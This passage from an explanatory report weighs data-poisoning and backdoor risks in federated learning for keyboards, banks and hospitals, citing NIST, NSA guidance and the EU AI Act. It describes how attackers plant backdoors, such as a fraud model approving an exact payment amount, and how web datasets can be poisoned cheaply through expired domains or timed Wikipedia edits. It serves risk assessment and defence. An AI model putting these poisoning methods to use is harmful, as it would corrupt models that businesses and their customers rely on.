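Suppose that a keyboard model and a bank's fraud model each handle ten million cases a day, and poisoning causes one extra error in every 10,000. The keyboard makes 1,000 more bad suggestions a day. If each one wastes a second, its users lose about 17 minutes in total. If the bank's 1,000 extra errors are missed fraudulent payments of $300 each, the bank or its customers lose $300,000 a day.

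The difference is larger still if an attacker can choose the errors. A rare false phrase in a keyboard reaches few people and does little harm, but a fraudster can personally make the rare payments that trigger a backdoor in a bank's fraud model. Suppose the model has learned to approve any payment of exactly $417.23 with a certain reference. Because no honest customer has ever made such a payment, a test on last year's payments would show no loss of accuracy, yet the fraudster could use the backdoor hundreds of times.

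A bank would also find it hard to keep fraudsters out of the training, because they open accounts and install the bank's app like anyone else. They have more reason to be patient than someone who wants to spoil a keyboard's word predictions.

A medical model's overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group of patients. If accuracy fell from 90 to 50 per cent for 2 per cent of patients and stayed the same for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall only to 89.2 per cent. NIST describes attacks of this kind, which need only a small number of false examples, in proportion to the size of the group. It cites a theoretical result that such attacks cannot always be stopped, and calls targeted poisoning in general "notoriously challenging to defend against".

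After a serious error, a bank or hospital has to find out what caused it. NIST describes poison forensics, in which investigators trace a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible. This requires the training set, which a federated operator does not have. Ludwig and colleagues add that nobody in a federated system has an overall view of the data, which also rules out some of the usual ways of evaluating a model.

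Ten partners could trace an error by training the model ten more times, leaving out a different partner each time, and seeing whose absence made the error disappear. That partner could then open its records to an auditor. Google could not do the same for the Japanese Gboard model, which drew on 8.5 million phones that Google cannot identify, and many of their owners will have since deleted the text. Google's new system collects the examples in encrypted form, but the keys expire, so investigators could not reopen them later either.

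### The Open Data Institute's assessment

Shteyn and colleagues rated how likely an organisation is to obtain each of six benefits that people often claim for federated learning. They rated scalability high, resource savings and improved accuracy medium, confidentiality and legal compliance low, and security "very low".

This rating describes the chance that adopting federated learning will improve security, not how often models get poisoned. Shteyn and colleagues reason that leaving the raw data where it is removes one risk, but sharing updates creates others, including poisoning. Their ratings are qualitative judgements. The report is also not entirely consistent, since its case study of Gboard credits the system with "minimising the possibility of malicious attacks" without explaining how.

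Researchers have found that federated learning lacks concrete guarantees of privacy and security. This makes it hard for a business to rely on the method or to quantify its risks for an audit. They give the example of industrial machinery, where many uses have strict safety and reliability requirements that federated learning cannot usually guarantee to meet.

Some defences offer guarantees against poisoning, but they make the model less accurate. These certified defences guarantee the model's accuracy on a given input as long as the number of malicious clients stays below a limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared two of them with plain averaging on the CIFAR10 photographs. The two defences reached 74.2 and 64.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.6 per cent for plain averaging. A business using one of them would have to accept between 12 and 23 more mistakes per 100 photographs, even if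 nobody attacked its model.

More organisations have adopted the method since 2023, when Shteyn and colleagues had yet to see a substantial proof of concept in finance. Kathy Lange, an analyst at the research firm IDC, names two Hong Kong banks that use it, Airstar Bank and livi bank, in *Federated Machine Learning Gives Enterprises a Competitive AI Advantage* (2026), an article in BizTech, a magazine published by the technology seller CDW. The banks train models with other institutions to detect fraud and money laundering and to predict credit risk. Several American medical centres use the method to outline tumours in scans.

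In the article's examples from finance and health, the participants are all institutions, and phones are mentioned only in connection with keyboards, which fits Verma's distinction. Lange says participants need clear agreements on data ownership, contributions and responsibilities. The article is evidence that businesses use federated learning with partners, but it does not mention poisoning, so it provides little evidence of how well their models would withstand an attack.

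### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for credit assessment, employment and education, and AI built into products such as medical devices. A keyboard's next-word model would probably not be classed as high-risk.

Article 15 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must also have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data.

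The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act fits federated learning awkwardly. It uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, while researchers in federated learning use the term for altered updates. Its paragraph on attacks also concerns "unauthorised third parties", but a prankster with an ordinary phone is an authorised participant. Another paragraph might cover pranksters, since it requires resilience to errors that arise when people interact with the system. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, a company could not ignore pranksters just because they had permission to take part.

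These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume it complies with the corresponding rules. But the standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore still have to judge for themselves which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

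*AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding guidance from the NSA and other security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends that organisations keep a signed record of where their training data came from, check the data for malicious material before using it, and remove suspicious examples before each round of training. An operator that cannot see the data on people's phones can do none of this in the usual way. Yet the guidance also recommends federated learning to protect privacy, along with cryptographic methods that hide the data further, and does not explain how an operator could follow both sets of advice.

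The agencies also advise businesses to consider requiring model suppliers to certify that their models are free from "known compromised data". Such a certificate would matter most for a model trained by the public, but it would give little assurance there, because a developer that has never seen the training data can truthfully say it knows of no compromised examples. The business would learn more by asking what limits the developer set on each phone's influence, how it tested the model and how quickly it could withdraw the model.

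The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance usually reflect a change in the world, while sudden ones are more likely to come from an attack. This advice could mislead a federated operator. Attackers with a few phones have to work slowly because the server rarely picks them, so the operator could mistake their attack for a change in the world.

In its voluntary guide, NIST warns that determined attackers can design updates to get past aggregation rules meant to exclude malicious ones. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise help somewhat, but they usually reduce accuracy and do not provide "complete mitigation". For targeted attacks, NIST suggests controlling who has access to the training data and recording where the data came from. Partners can agree to do both, but on a consumer's phone the person with access to the data may be the attacker.

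Privacy law limits what evidence an operator can collect. AEPD's *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* summarises a report by the Spanish data protection authority and its EU counterpart. The two authorities call for security across the whole federated system and warn companies not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous without a thorough analysis. A company that stored every phone's updates to trace poisoners might therefore be storing personal data, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

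### The case for relying on consumers' devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that simple defences that need little computation are enough to protect real systems, because attackers cannot control enough devices to do much harm. NIST supports part of their argument, noting that attacks on a federated model's general accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of the clients.

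The case for relying on such a model is strong for a keyboard, because the user sees every suggestion before accepting it and a bad one does almost no harm. Speech recognition is similar when the words appear on the screen. Data from people's own phones also reflects how they really write and speak, and the operator would have trouble getting such data any other way.

A business that trains on text and pictures from the web instead of consumers' devices is still exposed to poisoning. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what the dataset contains. The NSA and its partners report that control of enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost only $60. They also cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia by editing pages just before the site makes a copy for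 download. An attacker who spent $2,000 on phones, enough to make up 0.01 per cent of the smallest Gboard population, would probably achieve less. The web does have the advantage that a business can inspect the data it downloads.

The case for relying on such a model weakens as errors become more expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on general accuracy, but a fraudster would want to cause a specific error. They also say that attacks have no impact on the robust rules even when 1 per cent of clients are malicious, a share they consider unrealistically high, because accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most tests. A bank could not dismiss such small losses. If it handled ten million payments a day, a drop of even a tenth of a point would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions daily.

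### When reliance is reasonable

The table lists conditions by the severity of the worst likely error. These conditions are a judgement based on the evidence above and do not come from any official text.

| Worst likely error | Examples | When a business can reasonably rely on consumers' devices |
|---|---|---|
| A small nuisance that the user can see | Word suggestions, song recommendations | With norm bounding, equal weights, attestation, tests before release and an earlier model to go back to |
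| A loss that the business can reverse | Spam filtering, sorting customers' complaints | With the same defences, separate tests for small groups of users, and an easy way for people to report and correct mistakes |
| A serious or permanent loss | Approving payments, granting credit, diagnosing disease | Only if something else makes the final decision; otherwise it should train with known partners or on managed devices, with contracts, audits and limits on updates |

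The same feature can belong in different rows depending on how it is used. A wrong word is a nuisance in a text message but could be dangerous in a doctor's dictated prescription. A hospital that uses an ordinary speech recogniser for prescriptions should therefore apply the strictest conditions, even if the developer needed only the mildest.

A business that uses someone else's model can help clean it by training it further on data that the business has checked. NIST lists this among the ways to repair a model known to have a backdoor. But attackers have designed backdoors that survive some kinds of further training, so the business would still need to run its own tests and limit what the model may decide.

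A bank could use a fraud model trained on its customers' phones with much less risk if the model could send payments for extra checks but could not approve any that the bank's other checks would have stopped. A fraudster who planted a backdoor in the model still couldn't get a payment past those other checks. Similarly, a hospital could let a model add patients to a doctor's list but never remove them. Pranksters could still cause false alarms, so the bank or hospital would have to watch for a sudden increase in them and be ready to switch the model off.
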